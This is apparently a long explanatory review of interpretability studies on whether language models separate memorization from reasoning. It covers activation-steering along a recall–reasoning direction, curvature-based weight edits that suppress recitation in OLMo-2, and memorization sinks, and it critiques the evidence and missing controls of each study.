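Just before a model answers a question, each layer holds a long list of activations for the last token. Suppose the list had only two numbers, so that each question could be drawn as a point on paper. Recall questions, such as "What is the capital of the United States?", might cluster around the point (1, 2). Reasoning questions, such as "What is (5 + 2) × 3?", might cluster around (4, 6). The arrow from the recall cluster to the reasoning cluster, (3, 4), is a direction in activation space.

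Hong and colleagues calculated this arrow for each layer:

r = (mean activation on reasoning questions) − (mean activation on recall questions)

To find a question's position along the arrow, they scaled r to a length of 1 and projected the question's activations onto it. In the example, the arrow has a length of 5, so the scaled version is (0.6, 0.8). A question at (2, 3) is then at position 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6. The recall average is at 2.2 and the reasoning average at 7.2, so this question is on the recall side.

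The same arrow can be used to change a model's activations while it works, which researchers call steering:

new activations = old activations + α × r

With α = 0.5, the question at (2, 3) moves to (3.5, 5), and its position along the direction rises to 6.1, which is on the reasoning side. A negative α moves it toward recall.

### Sorting the questions

The researchers tested four model families: Llama3-8B, Gemma2-9B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and OLMo2-7B. They examined each model both as pretrained and after training to follow instructions.

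Their reasoning questions came from GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 school mathematics problems, and MGSM, a set of GSM8K problems translated into ten languages. Their recall questions came from PopQA, a set of factual questions about people, places and things, and the humanities part of C-Eval, a set of Chinese exams. They split a fifth source, the exam collection MMLU-Pro, into reasoning and recall parts, making six data sets in total.

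GPT-4o made this division by scoring each MMLU-Pro question from 0 (pure recall) to 1 (multi-step reasoning). Questions above 0.5 went into the reasoning part. GPT-4o was instructed to add 0.5 if a question contained numerical values and 0.3 for each calculation it required, and to subtract 0.4 if the answer appeared word for word in textbooks. A question with a number and one calculation would score 0.8.

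Three of the researchers scored 100 questions under the same instructions, and their average scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with GPT-4o's. This is good evidence that GPT-4o applied the rules as a person would. It doesn't show that the rules predict how a model will answer, because GPT-4o and the researchers scored the questions, not the models' answers.

In all eight models, most reasoning questions fell on one side and most recall questions on the other, especially in the middle layers. The same direction separated the two kinds of question in English and Chinese, and in multiple-choice and open formats. In three of the four families, the pattern was nearly the same before and after instruction training, so Hong and colleagues suggest that the direction forms during pretraining.

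### A switch or a continuum

Questions that GPT-4o scored higher also tended to lie further toward the reasoning side, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.84 in Llama3-8B and 0.75 in Mistral-7B. Two sets of programming tasks fell near the boundary. Hong and colleagues attribute this to programming needing both recall and reasoning, but the tasks might also have fallen there because they resemble neither group of questions.

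The paper describes models as switching between memorization and reasoning, or a "thinking mode", but also describes a spectrum with mixed cases in the middle. Both descriptions could be right. A model's position along the direction could vary smoothly while a later layer switches between two modes when that position crosses a threshold. Under the continuum hypothesis there would be no threshold, and under the separate-routes hypothesis the position might determine how much each route contributes.

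The correlations don't distinguish between these readings. If the direction perfectly separated two equally large groups of questions but ordered the questions within each group randomly, the rank correlation would still be 0.75. It would be somewhat higher if many questions shared the same score, as they did here. Positions rose progressively across GPT-4o's score levels, which is better evidence for a gradual scale. But that is a scale of questions, and the model could still answer each one in one of two modes.

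Hong and colleagues report only accuracy averaged over many questions, which can hide abrupt changes in the answers to individual questions. It would be more informative to steer the model on a single question, changing the steering strength α in small steps. If the model switches abruptly between recall and reasoning, its answer should change abruptly at some value of α.

### Steering toward recall or reasoning

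For the main steering test, the researchers used the four pretrained models without instruction training. They pushed activations toward recall on the recall questions and toward reasoning on the reasoning questions, at every token of the question but in only one layer. The table shows how many percentage points each model gained:

| Model | MMLU-Pro, recall part | PopQA | C-Eval | MMLU-Pro, reasoning part | GSM8K | MGSM |
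|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 7.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 9.3 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| Gemma2-9B | 12.6 | 1.1 | 0 | 15.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.8 | 0.8 | 5.8 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0 |
| OLMo2-7B | 5.6 | 0.9 | 2.9 | 5.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

No score fell, but 11 of the 24 gains were below two points. The average gain was 7.8 points on the two parts of MMLU-Pro and 2.0 on everything else. If steering unlocked a general ability to reason, one would expect an average gain of more than 1.9 points on GSM8K. The researchers chose the steering strength that worked best on separate validation questions, so they didn't fit it to the test questions. This method also screens out strengths that do harm, which makes losses unlikely to appear in the table.

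Hong and colleagues also selected 184 MMLU-Pro questions that Llama3-8B had answered incorrectly and whose position along the direction disagreed with GPT-4o's score. One was about the speed of a sound wave in air after its frequency is quadrupled. The model reasoned its way to a quarter of the original speed, although the speed doesn't depend on frequency. Steering the model toward recall corrected this answer and raised accuracy across the 184 questions from zero to 21%.

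Part of that rise could come from disturbing the model in any way. MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so a model that replaced a wrong answer with a random different one would be right 11% of the time. Steering with random directions of the same length would be a natural control, but Hong and colleagues don't report one. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) compared random directions with directions meant to separate three kinds of reasoning in Qwen3-14B. Steering with the reasoning directions corrected 40.0% of the questions that the model had got wrong, and steering with random directions corrected 31.7%. These figures are rough, because they come from at most 15 questions with only two or four options each, but they still make it hard to interpret the 21% without a control.

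All four of Hong and colleagues' models got better at GSM8K as α increased from zero, and steadily better at the recall part of MMLU-Pro as it decreased. A random disturbance would be unlikely to improve reasoning when α changes in one direction and recall when it changes in the other.

### Familiar problems and new versions of them

The experiment most relevant to memorization compares GSM8K with GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark made by turning 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filling each with 50 different sets of details, such as new numbers. The original problems may have been in the models' training data, but these 5,000 versions are much less likely to have been.

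When Hong and colleagues steered away from reasoning, accuracy fell more sharply on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K. At α = −0.05, GSM8K scores rose slightly. They infer that the models had seen GSM8K in training and partly answered it from memory. The shifts were small, with α ranging from −0.10 to 0.15, so the largest moved activations by 15% of the distance between the two averages.

Both benchmarks contain the same kind of problem, so the gap between them can't come simply from a difference between mathematics and trivia. It fits well with separate routes for recall and reasoning. If steering weakens calculation, the model can still use a stored answer for the original problem but not for a version with new numbers, much as GPT-4 may have used memory to correct its faulty rot-13 steps. The new versions may also be slightly harder, with any damage to the model affecting harder problems first.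 Steering along random directions would help test this too, since it should produce the same gap if general damage is the cause.

The study also doesn't compare each original problem's position along the direction with the positions of its 50 variants. If the direction reflects recall, the originals should lie closer to the recall side than the variants do.

### What the direction may be marking

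The main objection is that the direction may mark the type of question rather than the process that produces the answer. Most of the reasoning questions are about quantities, while most of the recall questions are about names and facts. A model that had memorized every answer in GSM8K would still need to recognize the questions as mathematics problems, if only to answer with a number, so its activations could show the same separation. Hong and colleagues tested a range of languages and formats, which rules out some superficial explanations but not this one, because mathematics problems contain numbers in any language.

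*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) measured how much of the separation simpler features can explain. The study used Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, with 200 mathematics problems and 200 factual questions. In an early version, the mathematics problems were so much longer than the factual questions that length alone distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.994. Nabi then matched the two groups by length, which reduced the AUC to 0.66.

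| Information used | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the question | 64.8% | 0.665 |
| Vocabulary | 96.0% | 0.991 |
| Position along one direction | 99.75% | 1.000 |
| All 1,024 activations in a layer | 99.75% | 1.000 |

A single direction did as well as a classifier that could use every activation in the layer. But a classifier that only counted words, with no access to the model, did almost as well, misclassifying 16 of the 400 questions compared with one for the direction. The claim that the direction captures something beyond vocabulary therefore rests on a difference of only 15 questions. These results come from one small model and one small set of questions, but the problem probably affects any study that takes its reasoning and recall questions from different sources.

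Sahoo and colleagues found that a probe could identify whether a question was deductive, inductive or abductive with 100% accuracy. Each type came from a different benchmark, so the probe could have done this just by recognizing the benchmark. When the researchers removed information about the source, the number of options and the length of the response from the activations, accuracy fell to chance. The drop is limited evidence that the probe relied on those features, because each source matched exactly one type of reasoning, and removing information about the source also removed information about the type. The researchers acknowledge that they may have removed a real signal as well.

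*Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) uses better controls to test probes that identify operations such as deduction and arithmetic in written reasoning. It reports that the probes still worked on passages containing words typical of a different operation. They also recognized arithmetic among passages chosen to control for the density of digits and formulas, though that test had only 49 passages.

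### Whether reinforcement learning turns the direction

Nabi also compared the small Qwen model with a public version that had undergone reinforcement learning on GSM8K. The cosine between the directions in the two versions averaged about 0.45 across the layers, which corresponds to an angle of about 63°. The two directions were still much more similar than random directions among 1,024 activations, which typically have a cosine of about 0.03. A new direction calculated from the GSM8K-trained version again separated the questions perfectly.

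A second study, *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Xia, Shi and colleagues, 2026), found that the direction barely turned during training. Xia and colleagues trained two larger Qwen3 models with a method that uses the direction to adjust rewards, favoring varied solutions on the reasoning side. The direction turned by 5.75° in one model and 4.86° in the other. The original direction also classified questions about as well after training as before, with accuracy going from 92.6% to 92.4% in the smaller model. Xia and colleagues therefore tested whether the direction was stable, although Nabi writes that their method assumes this without testing it.

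Several differences between the studies could explain the conflict. Xia and colleagues measured only the last layer, while Nabi averaged over all 28. Xia and colleagues' method also rewarded solutions according to the original direction and penalized departures from the original model, and both could have kept the direction from turning. Nabi used a model someone else had trained, so the details of its training are uncertain. Even if the direction turns, the model may not reason differently. Nabi found that the activations as a whole had shifted too, and a network can carry out the same calculation with its information arranged differently.

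### The same question, recalled or worked out

To separate how a model answers from the type of question it is answering, researchers need the same question answered by recall in one model and by derivation in another. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) came close to this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*. The model's scores on some older mathematics benchmarks rose after reinforcement learning, even when the rewards were random or wrong. It also showed signs of having memorized those benchmarks, while comparable Llama and OLMo models did not.

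Yan and colleagues treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before this training and right afterward. They trained a probe to tell leaked questions from others, and whenever it flagged a question, they halved the activity of 50 neurons in one layer. The probe flagged 79 of 128 leaked questions from one benchmark, and the model lost 19 of its correct answers. The probe flagged none of 130 problems from two newer sets.

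This is better evidence about process than a comparison of mathematics with trivia. Its weak point is the label, because a model can go from getting a question wrong to getting it right without having memorized the answer. In another of their tests, the original model already solved 78% of the leaked questions from the same benchmark. They also searched for their own signal rather than testing Hong and colleagues' direction.

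The logic puzzles that Xie and colleagues generated hint at what such a test might find. All the puzzles were of one type, and Llama3-8B's activations only weakly distinguished memorized from reasoned solutions (AUC 0.70). Noisy labels account for some of the gap between that figure and Nabi's 1.00. The rest suggests that activations reflect a difference in process much more weakly than the difference between a mathematics problem and a trivia question.

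A decisive experiment could divide such puzzles into two sets, A and B. Two copies of a model would first learn to solve puzzles of this type. One copy would train on the answers to set A until it could recite them, and the other would do the same with set B. Perturbing the puzzles would confirm that each copy recited the answers to its own set and worked out the answers to the other. Each puzzle would then test recall in one copy and reasoning in the other, with the same wording for both.

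If the direction reflects the process, the set that each copy memorized should fall closer to the recall side in that copy. If it reflects only the type of question, both sets should fall in the same place. Steering away from reasoning should also reduce a copy's accuracy more on puzzles it works out than on those it recalls, and steering along random directions of the same length should not produce this difference.

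## Removing memorized text from the weights

Steering changes a model's activations on one question at a time but not its weights. The weights hold everything a model retains from training, so deleting memorized text from them and retesting the model shows more directly what else depends on the same parts. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire did this with OLMo-2 7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025). Their edit removed most word-for-word recitation and spared most logical reasoning, but damaged arithmetic.

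### Sharp for one passage, flat on average

The edit relies on loss curvature, which measures how sharply a model's errors grow when its weights are nudged away from their trained values. A direction here means a particular combination of changes to many weights. If the curvature along a direction is h, then a nudge of size δ has this effect near the bottom of the loss:

increase in loss ≈ ½ × h × δ²

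A nudge of 0.1 adds 0.1 to the loss when the curvature is 20, but only 0.001 when it is 0.2.

Earlier studies had found that the loss on a single memorized example is sharply curved. Reciting a passage exactly requires certain weights to be very close to specific values, so a small change to them causes errors. Few other passages depend on those weights in the same way, so the loss averaged over many passages is nearly flat in the direction of that change.

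Suppose a model has trained on 100 passages and memorized ten of them. Two shared directions matter for every passage, with curvatures of 3 and 1. Each memorized passage also has a direction of its own, with a curvature of 20 for that passage and 0 for the other 99:

| Direction | Curvature for one memorized passage | Average over 100 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger shared direction | 3 | 3 |
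| Weaker shared direction | 1 | 1 |
| This passage's own direction | 20 | 0.2 |
| Own direction of each other memorized passage | 0 | 0.2 |

The average curvatures add up to 6. If an editor keeps the sharpest directions until they account for at least 60% of that total, it keeps only the two shared directions, which account for 67%, and deletes all ten memorized ones.

A direction's average curvature depends on how often the direction matters as well as how much, like the utility of a feature in Huang and colleagues' analysis of rare tasks. A general but seldom-used skill can therefore look like memorization. If the example also included a direction for arithmetic, with a curvature of 5 on ten of the passages, that direction's average would be 0.5. The total would rise to 6.5, and the two shared directions would still account for 62% of it, so the edit would delete the arithmetic direction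 too, even if it carried out a general method of adding.

### Ranking the parts of a weight matrix

The Hessian, which describes curvature exactly, is too large to calculate even for a single weight matrix. For a matrix with 4,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs, it would have 1.6 × 10¹⁵ entries. Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC, a simpler version of the method that Ruis and colleagues used to trace answers to training documents.

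They ran about 20 million tokens of text through the model. For each weight matrix W that they studied, they recorded the activations a going in and the gradients g at the output, which show how the loss would respond to a small change in each output. From these they calculated two covariance matrices:

A = average of a aᵀ  and  G = average of g gᵀ

Here aᵀ is the list a written as a row, so A records how strongly each pair of inputs varies together, and G does the same for the gradients. K-FAC then approximates the curvature for the whole matrix as

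H ≈ G ⊗ A

where ⊗ means multiplying every entry of G by every entry of A. In the example, G and A have only 116 million entries between them. The approximation treats the activations and the gradients as if they varied independently.

The next step splits A into separate input patterns v₁, v₂ and so on, with strengths μ₁, μ₂ and so on. (These are its eigenvectors and eigenvalues.) It splits G into output patterns uᵢ with strengths λᵢ in the same way. Each pairing of an output pattern i with an input pattern j is one component of W, and two numbers describe it:

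amount of the component in W: Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀ W vⱼ

curvature of the component: Πᵢⱼ = λᵢ × μⱼ

The researchers ranked the components by Πᵢⱼ, kept the highest until they made up 60% of the total curvature, and deleted the rest. The edited matrix is

W_edited = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢ vⱼᵀ, summed over the components they kept.

The researchers edited two of the three MLP matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25 of the model's 32 layers. The ranking requires no list of memorized text, but they chose the layers and the 60% threshold by testing many settings on passages they knew the model had memorized, so the method isn't entirely unsupervised.

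The ranking also doesn't account for how much of each component the matrix contains. Deleting a component changes the weights by Cᵢⱼ, so the expected increase in loss is closer to ½ λᵢ μⱼ Cᵢⱼ². A public reproduction project, *K-FAC Memorization Suppression*, proposes ranking by λᵢ μⱼ Cᵢⱼ² instead, but its page lists only expected results.

### How much recitation survives

Merullo and colleagues gave the model 64 tokens from each of a set of training passages and checked whether it produced the next 48 exactly. They also tested whether it could produce the last eight tokens of historical quotations that they had not used to design the edit.

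| Edit | Training passages recited | Unseen quotations recited | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Curvature (K-FAC) | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| Singular values (SVD) | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts ordinary text, and lower is better. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log P(each token, given the tokens before it))

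A perplexity of 19 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 19 equally likely tokens. The edit changed only six of the model's weight matrices, but it raised perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8, which means that the typical probability of the correct next token fell by about 17%.

BalancedSubnet is a supervised method that learns which individual weights to switch off so that the model fails on a chosen set of memorized passages but still predicts other text well. It suppressed passages like those it had trained on, but the model could still recite most of the quotations. In place of a memorized passage, the model tended to write nonsense, such as the word "measure" over and over, whereas after the curvature edit it usually wrote a plausible alternative. Given "Double, double toil and trouble", the curvature-edited model repeated the phrase instead of continuing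 with the next line of *Macbeth*, though it could still recite the opening of the US Constitution.

The SVD edit breaks a matrix into components using only the weights, without measuring curvature, yet it did almost as well as the curvature edit. This complicates the curvature explanation. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the two methods may happen to rank components similarly, but they didn't test this directly. The curvature edit had a clearer advantage in a model with 1 billion weights, which recited 27.7% of the quotations after the curvature edit and 39.6% after the SVD edit.

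The curvature edit also did better than the SVD edit in an image classifier trained with random labels on 10% of its images. It reduced how often the classifier gave these memorized labels from 81.6% to 3.5%. The classifier then gave the true label for 66.5% of these images, compared with 58.9% after the SVD edit. As with Doshi and colleagues' arithmetic network, the classifier could already work out right answers for images where it gave memorized wrong ones.

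The recitation scores probably overstate how much text the edit removed. When Merullo and colleagues perturbed the position of the prompts, the average run of exactly recited tokens doubled, from 6.6 to 13.3. They also had the model choose only the most probable token each time. In *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested their own edit of an earlier OLMo model more strictly, generating 21 outputs per passage using several methods. For 24% of the passages they had tried to suppress, at least one output closely matched the original. They didn't test the curvature edit, but it might well look less thorough under the same conditions. Merullo and colleagues don't claim that it fully erased anything.

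### What else the edit damages

The researchers then compared the edited model's scores on other tasks with its original scores:

| Type of task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text provided (open-book) | 93–99% |
| Questions answered from memory (closed-book) | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Recitation | 3–16% |

The tasks at the two ends of the table differ clearly, but those between them form a gradient, so memorization and reasoning are less neatly separated than Gülen (2025) reported in *New research shows AI logic survives even when its memory is erased*. Comparing open-book and closed-book questions is especially useful because the question can stay the same. On the trivia collection TriviaQA, the model kept 95% of its score when it had the relevant article and 83% when it didn't.

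Individual results vary more than these ranges suggest. Accuracy fell from 29.2% to 11.6% on multistep arithmetic and from 62.4% to 39.6% on counting objects. The mathematics figures also understate the loss on tests where a model can guess. On the MMLU-Pro exams, the edited model's mathematics score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, or 68% of the original. But guessing among ten options gives about 10%, so the model lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. Its computer science score stayed at 26%, so the exam format doesn't explain the drop in mathematics.

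In one word problem, the edited model got only the final addition wrong. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. Both versions of the model wrote the same steps and correctly calculated 80 and 160. The original then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 260, while the edited version wrote 220. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a plain-language account of the work, attributes much of the drop in math performance to arithmetic errors like this one. The paper notes that the two versions' solutions weren't always this similar.

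The apparent improvement in logic is less convincing. Accuracy on true-or-false expressions rose from 76.4% to 81.2%, and the paper illustrates this with a problem that only the edited model got right. However, both models mistakenly evaluate "False or not True" as true. The edited model reaches the right answer because it then writes "and" where the original wrote "or". The example is evidence that the edit changed the solution, but weaker evidence that it improved the reasoning.

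The model's recall of rare facts fell more than its recall of common ones. Its scores for naming a country's largest city or a band's lead singer hardly changed, while its score for naming a company's chief executive fell by 78%. The ranking from common to rare is only approximate, because the researchers took it from measurements of how an earlier OLMo model represents each kind of fact. The kinds of fact also differ in ways other than frequency. For example, a country's largest city is often its capital, which gives a model another way to find the answer.

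Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations for the damage to arithmetic. The model may have memorized the sums, or it may calculate them using precise but narrowly used parts of the network. Those parts could include the stored fragments that language models combine when they add. The edit would delete both memorized sums and narrowly used parts, as it did in the example with 100 passages, so the damage can't show which explanation is right.

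After the BalancedSubnet edit, the model recited only 6% of the training passages but kept 90% of its score on school mathematics problems, compared with 66% after the curvature edit. Blocking particular passages therefore doesn't have to disable arithmetic, and removing rarely used structure in general does more harm.

### Repeating the edit in smaller networks

The closest independent test comes from Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*. They used networks small enough to calculate a layer's curvature without K-FAC, and measured it as Fisher information, the version of curvature that K-FAC approximates. One network learned to classify ordinary photographs and 500 images of random noise with arbitrary labels.

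When the researchers kept only about 45 of the sharpest directions in the first layer, the network stayed almost as accurate on photographs but classified fewer than 30% of the noise images as it had in training. In the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of image rose together as the researchers kept more directions.

Small transformers trained to infer a numerical rule from examples showed a similar effect. During training, they first became better at inferring new rules, then got worse as they memorized the training rules. Deleting flat directions from an MLP layer recovered about half of the lost ability but worsened performance on the memorized rules. Doing the same to an attention layer worsened performance on both new and memorized rules.

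The separation also depended on the data used to measure curvature. In a network trained with 10% wrong labels, one late layer showed a clear separation when the researchers measured curvature on correctly labeled images, and a weaker one when they included the wrong labels.

If 40 of the 100 passages in the earlier example involved arithmetic, the average curvature for arithmetic would be 2 instead of 0.5. The edit would then keep arithmetic and delete the weaker shared direction. Merullo and colleagues' ordering of skills in OLMo-2 may therefore partly reflect how common each skill is in the text they sampled. Repeating their edit with curvature measured on text rich in mathematics would test this.

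Bernstein and colleagues also show, in a simple linear model, that weak but useful features can become mixed with memorized noise. When few labels are wrong, deleting anything makes the predictions worse. They caution against treating their results as a method for editing larger models, whose layers may behave differently.

### Isolating memorized text during training

In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) argue that ordinary training entangles memorized text with general language ability, so removing the text afterward usually does harm. They trained small models on children's stories, repeating 100 of them 128 times. In a second version, the repeated items included strings of random tokens. They then located the neurons that seemed to store the repeated material and switched them off. Removing the natural stories damaged the models' general predictions more than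 removing the random strings did.

A natural story has much in common with other text, so a network can memorize it partly with components it already uses. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, give the example of a memorized sentence with a person's phone number. Any competent model can predict "is" after "phone number", but only the digits require memory of that sentence. They compared models with others that had seen less of the same text. The 10% of tokens where a model had the largest advantage in predicting the text accounted for 30% to 89% of its total advantage, depending on the model and the text.

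Ghosal and colleagues first tried to separate memorization from general ability by letting repeated stories change only one set of neurons and all other text change only another. The model learned more slowly, and its general predictions still came to depend on the memorization neurons. Their better method, memorization sinks, keeps 70% of the neurons in each MLP layer active for all text. The remaining 30% form a pool, and each document activates its own fixed subset of that pool whenever it appears. After training, the researchers delete the pool.

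The method uses gradient interference. Training on other documents keeps overwriting what the shared neurons store about a particular story, while reinforcing anything useful for many documents. The story's own subset of the pool is active less often, so what is stored there lasts longer. Once the model predicts the story well, training pushes the shared neurons less strongly to memorize it.

In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, deleting the pool removed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated stories and new ones. The models still predicted new text about as well as normally trained ones. The separation was incomplete, and the method requires knowing which documents are copies of one another. It still worked when 10% of these labels were wrong, but much less well when half were. Ghosal and colleagues measured prediction error on text, so it remains unknown whether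 arithmetic and rare facts would survive this method better than they survived the curvature edit.

### The missing opposite edit

An edit that stops recitation but spares logic might only show that recitation is more fragile. Suppose an edit damages every ability equally, so that the model chooses the right token 93% of the time. It will still answer 93% of questions that need a single token but recite only 3% of 48-token passages (0.93⁴⁸). Those numbers are close to OLMo-2's, although the model in this example has no separate mechanism for memory.

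Equal damage can't explain all the results. It would have left 56% of the eight-token quotations intact, but the edited model recited only 16.1% of them. It would also have spoiled many of the longer written solutions to logic problems. Still, the example shows why one-way evidence is limited.

Neuropsychologists deal with this problem by looking for a double dissociation. If one patient has lost ability A but not B, and another has lost B but not A, then neither ability can simply be the more fragile one. For language models, this would require a second edit that removes logical reasoning and leaves recitation intact.

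*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of this kind for other abilities. The researchers tested six models with 24 to 123 billion weights on 46 tasks involving language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning or social reasoning. For each task, they found and disrupted the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on other tasks of the same type and 2.5% on tasks of different types. Disrupting language neurons barely affected reasoning, and disrupting formal-reasoning neurons had little effect on other abilities.

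Han and colleagues didn't include recitation among their four types. They also grouped arithmetic with logic under formal reasoning, whereas the curvature edit damaged arithmetic and spared logic. The two findings are compatible if arithmetic and logic share some important neurons but arithmetic also relies on narrower components. Even within a type, the most important neurons for two tasks overlapped by only 12.9% on average.

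Other edits damage reasoning. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that disabling selected attention heads in Qwen3 reduced its accuracy on logic problems far more than disabling random ones, though the difference was less clear in Llama 3.1 and Mistral. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing heads that combine information hurt reasoning faster than removing heads that mainly preserve it. No published study appears to have shown that a model can lose its logical reasoning this way and still recite long passages.

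An edit that impairs reasoning but spares recitation may not exist. If models memorize natural text using their general language ability, as Ghosal and colleagues argue, then damaging widely shared components would harm recitation too. That would be consistent with Du and colleagues' finding that memorized errors in small networks depended on the general procedure. Logic-specific attention heads are a better target, since reciting a poem shouldn't require them. The missing evidence could come from testing recitation after disabling those heads and comparing the result with that of a random edit that raises perplexity by the same amount.
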